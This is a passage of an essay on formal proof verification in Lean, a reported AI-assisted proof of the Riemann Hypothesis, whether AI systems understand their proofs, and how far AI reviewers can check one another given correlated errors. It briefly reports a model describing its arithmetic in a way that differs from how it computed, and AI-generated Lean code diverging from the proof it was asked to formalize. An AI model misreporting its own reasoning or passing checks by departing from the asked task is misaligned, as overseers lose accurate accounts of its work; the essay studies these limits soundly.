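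The proof files are another weak point. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warns that, because Lean is a general-purpose programming language, malicious code anywhere in them can spoil the verification or even destroy files. The remedy is to export the finished terms as non-executable data and give only these to the checkers.

None of these precautions helps if the formal statement is the wrong one. Lean's natural numbers start at 0. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one returns 0 (for example, 2 − 3 = 0).

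Suppose someone claims that a smaller number minus a larger one can equal 0. They write in Lean that there are natural numbers a and b such that a < b and a − b = 0, and prove it by taking a = 2 and b = 3. Every kernel will correctly accept the proof, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will believe something false. Changing one symbol in the code, to use integers instead of natural numbers, would make the claim provably false, because a − b = 0 would then imply that a = b.

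*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example. A textbook defines a number as the least n for which a certain equation has no solution, and then calculates with it. If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists and the calculation is meaningless. But a natural translation into Lean defines the number as the least element of a set, and Lean returns 0 when that set is empty. The code still compiles, and the calculation uses 0 in place of the number that doesn't exist.

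Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can always tell whether anything fits a definition like this one, even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem. That is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in general. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their result rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent someone from checking a particular statement. Human readers of the textbook have no general method either.

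A formal statement sometimes fails to match the claim it is meant to express. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Within five minutes, another user pointed to a line in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. If a placeholder stood in for the zeta function, the theorem was not about the Riemann Hypothesis. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined a book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements were done, and who could not find one without a fatal error.

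Sometimes the statement is harder to formalize than the proof. Kevin Buzzard gave an example in a December 2025 discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The mathematician Peter Scholze had challenged Lean users to formalize a difficult theorem of his. The written argument reduced the theorem in under ten lines to a claim about undergraduate-level objects, then proved that claim in about eight pages. The volunteers formalized the eight pages in six months, but the reduction took them over a year, partly because Lean did not yet have definitions of the theorem's objects. Buzzard added that he had always resisted trusting AI to formalize definitions.

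### How people checked the Riemann proof

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that gave Mathlib its theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The paper came out more than a year before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have shaped the definitions to suit it.

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are well-understood zeros. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one, just as it assigns 0 to 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Whoever wrote the statement had to know this, and so does anyone who wants to judge whether it is right.

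A reader might still wonder whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ..., contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step share no factor greater than 1. The proof uses close relatives of the zeta function, and badly wrong definitions would probably have blocked the proof. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the definitions are right.

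The checkers then had to establish that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the theorem's statement was identical to the definition in Mathlib, and that two independent comparison tools ruled out a quiet switch to an easier statement. SafeVerify, a tool of this kind listed in the Lean package directory Reservoir, checks whether a file of submitted proofs proves the intended statements in a separate file.

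On 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified in a joint statement "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they had checked that the problem was correctly stated, that the code compiled, that the theorem in the code was the intended one, and that its proof was valid. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people had independently built the library and obtained the same proof file. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

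Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a detailed public record of the checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line a second without stopping would take about two hundred days. Sutherland compiled every file without an error and then ran independent checkers on the proof. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted every file after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps that five files had reached. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

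A few checks were unfinished when the communities announced their verdict. On 22 November Lean's official kernel was still checking the full export, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), although ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* notes that it had already accepted each file separately. The theorems cover the Riemann Hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, the relatives of the zeta function that appear in the proof of Dirichlet's theorem, but not the wider families of functions for which mathematicians expect something similar to hold.

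For the proof to be wrong, it seems that either several separately written kernels would have to share a flaw that the proof happens to rely on, or a published definition already used to prove known theorems would have to be wrong. Hales's referees could not rule out an error in his reasoning, but an error of that sort could survive here only if all these programs missed it. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt as calling the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct". He could say so before anyone understood it because none of the checks depended on following the argument.

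### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result as both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compared the two and found that their arguments differ in places, so the code can't be assumed to confirm the paper.

They introduce the problem with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that compiled. The Lean proof was correct, but the proof they had asked ChatGPT to translate was not.

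The usual way of producing Lean code with AI makes the code likely to diverge from the written proof. An AI system starts from the written proof, drafts a version in Lean, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel tests whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

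One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper uses m + 4 derivatives of a smooth function to bound the first m derivatives of a related function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Both arguments break the function into waves and need the sizes of the waves to add up to a finite total. With four extra derivatives, the sizes shrink in proportion to the third power of the frequency, which is enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes them shrink in proportion to the fourth power, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

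Bastounis and colleagues also compare the paper's bound on how pressure contributes to the flow with the Lean version. The Lean code splits the relevant integral differently, applies different inequalities and reaches a bound with an extra quantity. They say this bound cannot be turned back into the paper's.

None of this puts the theorem in doubt. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they take no position on whether the paper's proof is wrong. The paper's lemma about derivatives may well be true, since four extra derivatives are enough for the sum it relies on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

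If OpenAI is right, though, Lean has checked only one of them. The other, which people can read, needs a referee like any other paper. Someone who learns the argument from the paper cannot rely on the code to catch a mistake in it. OpenAI could reply that it promised only to formalize the paper's "results", not to match every intermediate bound. That seems fair as a description of the code, but OpenAI would still be conceding that the code doesn't check the paper's argument.

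This problem did not arise for the Riemann proof in November because there was no written version that could differ from it. It will arise as people publish explanations of the proof. An explanation could be clear, persuasive and wrong about how the proof works, and the checks on the 17 million lines would not reveal the error.

### How much a person still has to understand

People can reduce how much they have to read. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that lists each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the author's paper and marks anything the paper leaves implicit. In one case the code was about 26,000 lines long, but the author only had to read the list to confirm that it stated the right result. On another of its creators' papers, the system proved 20 of 29 results and showed that two were false and could not be repaired. *Paper2Lean* (2026) translates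 whole papers automatically, but its evaluation still uses expert reviewers to judge whether the statements are faithful.

More formal work can't remove this last step. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, which is a sensible way to catch a bad definition. But those statements are formal too, and somebody has to recognize at least one of them as what Riemann meant. That takes a good deal of understanding of the zeta function and of Lean's conventions, but no understanding of theta lifts or anything else in Alpöge's argument.

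Somebody also has to understand the checker. A kernel is small enough for one person to write, and several people have done so. Most mathematicians will never read one and will rely on those who have. This is ordinary epistemic dependence on people who can explain what they did and be questioned about it. Verification therefore still requires human understanding, but only of the statement and the checker, not of the proof.

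A machine check only works for claims that someone can write as a formal statement, which leaves out many judgements even in mathematics. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but can't determine for a journal whether a theorem is interesting. Outside mathematics, the gap between the formal statement and the intended one is usually much wider. Valid mathematics can rest on a model that leaves something out, as in Park's example of the collapsed bridge, and Lean can't detect the omission. For a diagnosis or a prison sentence, there may be no agreed model. A kernel can't check that a patient has a particular disease or that a prison sentence is fair, because nobody knows how to state those claims so that they follow from axioms by fixed rules.

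## Do AI systems understand the results they produce?

If anyone understood the whole proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, it was Claude. Alpöge said he couldn't follow long stretches of it, and the kernels that checked it don't understand anything. We can ask whether Claude's understanding is good enough for us only if Claude did understand the argument. Otherwise there was no understanding to substitute for ours, and the theorem rested on verification alone.

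Researchers have long disagreed about whether machines can understand. In *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute cite a survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. Part of this disagreement is about what models can do, which experiments can settle. The rest is about what "understand" means, and a test score won't change the mind of someone who thinks understanding has to be conscious.

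### What the systems can do with their own proofs

If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad argues, then a system that has those abilities understands. We can use Hills's six abilities as a checklist if we set aside her further condition that one must believe the result and the reason for it. The table shows how strong the public evidence was, as of early December 2026, that a system has each ability for results the system itself proved.

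| What the system would do with a result it proved | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the result | Shown, mainly with other people's proofs |
| Explain the result in its own words | Shown for some results, doubtful for the Riemann Hypothesis |
| Derive the result from the reason for it | Shown |
| Derive a similar result from a similar reason | Doubtful |
| Name the reason, given only the result | Doubtful |
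| Name the matching reason, given a similar result | Untested |

The evidence is strongest for the ability to derive a result from the reason for it, because a formal proof that the kernel accepts is a complete derivation. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warns that language models can lose track of the structure of a long argument. They produce text one piece at a time, which keeps neighbouring steps coherent but doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is. The Riemann proof shows that this weakness no longer rules out very long proofs. But the ability may belong to Claude and Lean together, because Lean keeps an exact record of what Claude has proved and what remains, as a mathematician might on paper.

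AI systems can also follow other people's arguments. People used them to find problems in Masullo's draft, and pointing to the step where an argument fails is a fairly demanding test of whether a system has followed it. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is weaker evidence, because a system can get code to compile by departing from the written argument.

AI systems sometimes explain their results well, but sometimes people have to supply the explanation. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, report that many of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October contain sophisticated explanatory narratives and unexpected conceptual connections. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle together produced a Lean proof that resolved Erdős problem 728. Moradifam notes that Sothanaphan then translated it into an ordinary argument.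 After an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture in May, mathematicians again made the argument understandable. Radziwiłł drastically shortened one OpenAI manuscript, which also suggests that the system that wrote it had missed what mattered, although perhaps nobody had asked it for a short version.

It is harder to tell whether a system can give the reason for a new result. If someone asks Claude why the Riemann Hypothesis is true, it will answer, but an examiner must know the reason to mark the answer, and in November no examiner did. This test will become possible as people come to understand the proof.

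The abilities that involve new cases are hard to judge too. The extensions of the Riemann proof by Alpöge and Claude and by Axiom look relevant, but outsiders can't easily tell how much people contributed to them. A cleaner test would be to change an assumption in one of a system's own theorems and ask the system what still holds, and why, before it could search for a new proof. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the best evidence about new cases comes from experiments on much simpler material.

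### Models that define a concept and misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first explain why exams work on people. A concept such as the haiku has endless possible examples, but a teacher needs only a few questions to find out whether a pupil understands it, because people misunderstand in predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

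Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that marks each possible example as correct or incorrect. Only one such function is right, and the mistaken ones people hold form a small set. A good exam is a short list of questions chosen so that anyone with one of these mistaken interpretations gets at least one question wrong. But a language model's mistaken interpretations might form a different set, so it could answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the sham villages.

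"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model was asked to define a concept and, if it did so correctly, to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they did, they still failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. For judging examples, the paper reports an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing. Guessing is wrong half the time, so the models misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples.

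In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether it rhymed, answered that it didn't. This behaviour would be odd in a person, whether or not they understood the scheme.

The evidence for these failures is stronger than the inference that the models' understanding is a mere illusion. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, but the pupil who has memorised "because they pair off" is a human counterexample. They partly meet this objection by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly before crediting them with the concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later tasks. Avigad's account of understanding describes these models better. He thinks that when we say a student understands the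 concept of a group, we credit her with a loose bundle of abilities, such as stating the definition, recognizing groups, telling different kinds apart and applying theorems about them. On this view, a model that defines a concept correctly and judges 72 per cent of examples correctly has part of the bundle, so it understands the concept patchily.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the systems that produced proofs in autumn 2026. One failure, in which a model contradicts itself when judging an example it produced earlier, was already disappearing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on this measure, where 1 again means guessing, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was still among the worst at editing examples, with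 a failure rate of 52 per cent.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measures patchiness directly, using 1,600 puzzles on coloured grids, 100 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "count". Each puzzle shows three grids before and after some change. The model must work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the new grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

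If each answer were an independent draw with a 63 per cent chance of success, the model would get all ten right in about one puzzle in a hundred. It got all ten right much more often than that, which suggests that it had found some of the rules. In many other puzzles, it seems to have found an approximation of the rule, which worked for some grids but not others. A proof has to be entirely correct, so a system that understands this unevenly needs a checker.

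Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, and frontier models are better at such puzzles. In 2025 people could still cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the original set of grid puzzles, as easy for humans and hard for language models. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, in *Claude Opus 5*, reported a verified score of 97.5 per cent for that model on the first version of the test. This contradicts the claim that language models can't infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, but it doesn't show whether they then apply the rule every time, which is what the ten grids measure. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. In its experiments, models had to learn a new structure from the prompt and use it for another task. Many frontier reasoning models did markedly better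 than open ones but didn't completely solve the task.

### Searle's Chinese room

Some philosophers think no test of this kind could show understanding. John Searle gave the best-known argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Suppose Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a closed room while people outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He uses an English manual to choose which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. The manual is so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what the questions or answers mean. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

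The argument grants the machine every ability that a questioner could test. Better scores therefore can't refute it, and poor scores don't support it.

According to the systems reply, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, made up of him, the manual and his notes, does. Searle answered that he could memorise the manual, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, he argued, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

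Searle's answer is not decisive, because he relies on introspection and reports the result in English. If memorising the manual had created a second set of abilities in him, cut off from his English, he would still say that he doesn't understand. A Chinese speaker also understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does. But these points show only that the whole system might understand, and defenders of the systems reply still need a reason to think that it does.

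The robot reply adds a connection to the world, which seems to be missing from the room. If the program ran in a robot with cameras and arms, the character for "hamburger" would be linked to actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough by itself for understanding.

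The robot reply has little to offer in mathematics, because neither a camera nor a mathematician can see the zeta function. A mathematician's thoughts may be about the zeta function because she knows how it is connected to the primes, to complex numbers and to other functions, and a program could represent such connections too. One could object that human ideas of number begin with counting real things. That is plausible for the number 5, but it's hard to see how counting helps anyone understand theta lifts.

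Searle's description does fit proof assistants very well. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) discusses a similar complaint that Yehuda Rav made in 1999. Rav thought that a formalized proof is no longer about its subject, such as groups or manifolds, and consists only of symbols manipulated by rules. He also thought that automated theorem provers aren't the kind of thing that can have new ideas. The second claim was reasonable in 1999, when the programs searched mechanically for proofs, but it is hard to maintain now if Alpöge is right that Claude suggested the length of the chain of theta lifts.

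### Does grasping have to be conscious?

Searle is aware of what the words mean when he reads English, but not when he copies Chinese characters. This suggests that the room lacks the conscious experience needed for understanding. David Bourget defends a view of this kind in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017).

Bourget's example is a person who sees only in shades of grey but believes, with good reason, that ripe tomatoes are red. The belief is true, but the person doesn't fully grasp it. Bourget compares two explanations. One is that grasping a claim means being able to draw the right inferences from it, and the other is that it involves having the right conscious experience. The colour-blind person can learn the inferences. They can know that red things look more like orange things than green ones, that red light has a long wavelength, and that a red tomato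 is probably ready to eat. They still seem to be missing something, and Bourget argues that conscious experience explains this better than inference does.

If he is right, a system without experiences grasps nothing, however good its proofs are. This wouldn't settle whether Claude understands, because nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. Hadari and Koberda think understanding must be directed at something, a property called intentionality, and they treat it as an open question whether these systems have intentionality or consciousness.

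The usual reply is that an unconscious grasp of a result can serve as well as a conscious one. A mathematician who understands a proof still understands it when she is asleep or thinking about lunch. Discoveries can also come from unconscious work. Poincaré described stepping onto a bus, with his mind on something else, and suddenly realizing that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He attributed this to long unconscious work. If he was right, he found the connection before he was conscious of it.

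A defender of Bourget could say that Poincaré understood the connection only when it came to mind, and that the sleeper understands her proof only in the sense that she could bring it to mind. This is consistent, but it means consciousness is the form understanding takes for us at certain moments, while something else finds the proof and notices the errors.

Colour is also an unusually favourable example for Bourget, because the look of red is part of what we mean by "red". It is less clear what experience someone would lack if they could do everything an expert can do with the Gaussian-integer proof about sums of two squares. Avigad says that seeing this proof for the first time typically produces an aha moment, and that it gives even seasoned experts a warm feeling. He takes the feeling as a sign that there is something to explain, and explains it by what the proof enables people to do.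 But someone who could pass every test on a proof might sincerely say it had never clicked for them, and it would be strange to tell them they were wrong. Bourget has identified something people care about, even if they can do mathematics without it.

### What researchers find inside the models

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that it may be a mistake to expect a yes-or-no answer to whether AI systems understand. Humans tend to understand through compact concepts and models of cause and effect, which they can build from little data. Language models draw on enormous numbers of statistical associations. These could be different modes of understanding that suit different problems. But associations can also produce the right answers without any understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments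 by relying on cues such as the word "not". When researchers removed the cues, its performance fell to chance.

Looking at how a model reaches its answers helps to tell the difference, but Searle's thought experiment leaves this out. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) collect evidence from researchers who study what the components of neural networks do. They start from the idea that understanding is seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it.

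The lowest level of understanding is having a concept, which connects the different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. So the pattern affects what the model produces, rather than just accompanying mentions of the bridge.

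At the next level, a model connects concepts into a picture of a situation. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Each move can flip several discs, so the list doesn't directly reveal which player holds a square. Yet researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the network produced moves that were legal only in that position. This is evidence against the view that a system trained on symbols can't represent anything beyond them. Searle could still say that representing something isn't the same as understanding it, but the network is clearly doing more than matching one string of moves to another.

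The highest level is grasping a principle that unifies many facts. The best example is a tiny network that learned to add on a loop of 113 numbers, where 112 is followed by 0. On this loop, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised the sums it had seen and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

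By then it had found a method. It treats each number as a rotation, so that adding numbers means adding angles, and going past 112 takes care of itself. To choose an answer to a + b, it gives each candidate c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the number of times the circle turns as the numbers run once round the loop. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, however, the candidates next to it score 0.998, which is too close. With k = 30, the neighbours drop to about −0.1, but now a candidate 49 steps away scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five different values of k, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

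Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, which seems too generous. The circuit can derive a result from a principle and do the same in new cases, but it can't follow an explanation, give one, or name the principle it uses. A pocket calculator also applies a general method to sums it has never been given, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. The network did find its method through training, whereas engineers designed the calculator's, but on an ability view the origin of an ability shouldn't matter. The circuit does show that training can replace memorised cases with a principle, which many sceptics about language models had doubted.

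Mondorf and colleagues found signs of similar organization in a much larger model. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, representations of puzzles that need the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, are closer together than those of puzzles that need different operations. This held in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50, and in 72 per cent after the researchers matched the puzzles for visual similarity. They haven't shown that the model uses this organization to solve the puzzles.

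The principled mechanisms in a large model also work alongside cruder ones, in what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines one pathway that estimates the total at around 92 with others that work out the last digit, giving 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1. That correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it isn't how the model found the answer. Hills's list requires only the explanation. Hamami and Morris would also want the reasoning behind the answer, which in this case differs from the explanation the model gave.

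The mixture can also produce the wrong verdict. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to plausibility can outweigh it. The models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, for example that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at noticing and overriding it, and that we should therefore trust a model's understanding less than its results might suggest. This is a good reason for caution about an argument that only a language model has assessed. It matters much less for a proof in Lean, because the plausibility of the conclusion doesn't affect the kernel's check.

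The most reasonable answer is that current systems have some understanding, in the sense of having certain abilities, but that it is more uneven than an expert's. For the Riemann proof, Claude has shown it can produce the derivation, but nobody yet knows how well Claude can explain it.

### Which jobs need consciousness?

Certifying a result requires only the abilities involved in understanding, not the conscious experience of it. Having that experience doesn't make a referee's verdict more reliable. Extending a result also requires only these abilities, especially the ability to apply a reason to new cases, for which the evidence about AI systems is weakest.

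A teacher needs to explain, follow a pupil's attempts and find another explanation when the first one fails. None of this requires the teacher to be conscious, although a pupil who wants to feel that a proof makes sense wants conscious understanding.

Explaining and correcting a result requires only the relevant abilities, but being accountable for it may require more. It makes little sense to blame something that can't mind being blamed, which is a reason to think that consciousness matters for accountability. But a company or a court can be answerable without having experiences of its own.

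The conscious sense of understanding is clearly needed only where understanding is worth having in itself. Someone who sees for the first time why every column in the two rows of numbers adds up to 101 enjoys seeing it, while a system with all six abilities but no conscious experience would not enjoy it.

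## Can one AI system's understanding serve as the check on another's?

More than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release have no formal proof of their main result, so someone has to read them, and few people can. A second AI system could read them instead. If that system understood an argument well enough to find the mistakes in it, its understanding would meet the verification requirement in place of ours.

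There is a good case for using one AI system to check another. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired on page 400, and it can reread a whole manuscript each time the author changes a line. It can be as capable as the system that wrote the proof, while for some results there may be no human referee that capable. A company that can run one reviewer can also run a hundred. People using AI models quickly found problems in Masullo's draft, which gives some idea of the benefit.

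AI systems already do some reviewing that specialists used to do. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. The formal statements relied on 218 definitions that OpenAI supplied, and someone still had to judge whether the statements were the right ones. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed" and concludes that another model, not a human specialist, had judged the statements.

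One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups, soon drew a critique that itself looked machine-written. The critique claimed that the groups lacked a property the conjecture requires, and a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it. Some people who followed the dispute made up their minds by asking language models which side was right. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians still had not agreed on an answer.

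### How well AI systems review proofs

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, on 700 problems of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia writes its answers in ordinary prose, and its built-in verifier, which also works in prose, decides which might be correct. The verifier passed 212. Mathematicians graded these and reached a definite verdict on 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

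More than two thirds of the answers that received a definite verdict were wrong, although the verifier had passed them all. The verifier was still useful because it filtered out 488 answers that the mathematicians had no time to read, though it may have discarded some good ones. Missing some errors is acceptable if people check the answers a verifier passes, but not if the verifier's decision is final.

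Aletheia's run dates from December 2025, and models have improved since, but later tests still show weaknesses. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models' grading of solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with experts' grading, and concluded that even the best models had considerable room for improvement.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for AI graders that cut wrongful acceptances of prose proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. But the graders also rejected more correct proofs, and they agreed with human graders no more often overall. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which had AI agents check 21 proofs step by step, reports that some false alarms arise because specialists leave many conventions unstated and models mistake harmless uses of them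 for errors. It suggests that the reviewer ask a human expert when a serious ambiguity comes up.

An AI reviewer may not have to be as capable as the AI whose work it checks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than frontier models at grading competition proofs, though they were also less consistent. With specialised prompts, one of the small models, Qwen3.5-35B, performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes sense, because finding a mistake in a proof is often easier than coming up with the proof.

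A reviewer's objection is also easier for a person to check than its approval. If the reviewer objects that step 12 divides by zero, a person can look at step 12, whereas an approval doesn't point to any particular step. Asking a second reviewer helps only if it would notice things the first missed.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose a proof contains an error, and each of two reviewers misses such errors with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

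m² + r·m(1 − m).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's score has variance m(1 − m), and r is the amount by which the chance of a double miss exceeds m², divided by that variance. When r is 1, the reviewers always miss the same errors.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
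| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

An independent second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer only roughly halves the rate in both cases. Dividing the formula by m gives the probability that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed, m + r(1 − m), which gets close to r as m gets small. So when the reviewers are good, nearly all the errors that get past both do so because of the correlation.

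Adding reviewers doesn't help much either. Statisticians estimate that n reviewers with an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring that figure above two.

### How similar AI systems' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking randomly among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

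*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports newer measurements of r. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar figure of 7.4 when m is 8 per cent and r is 0.56. Together, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

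*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people doing the same kinds of task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

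Kohli counted the answer most of a hundred people had chosen as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel did no better on a test with fixed answers, where it was worth 2.0. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people.

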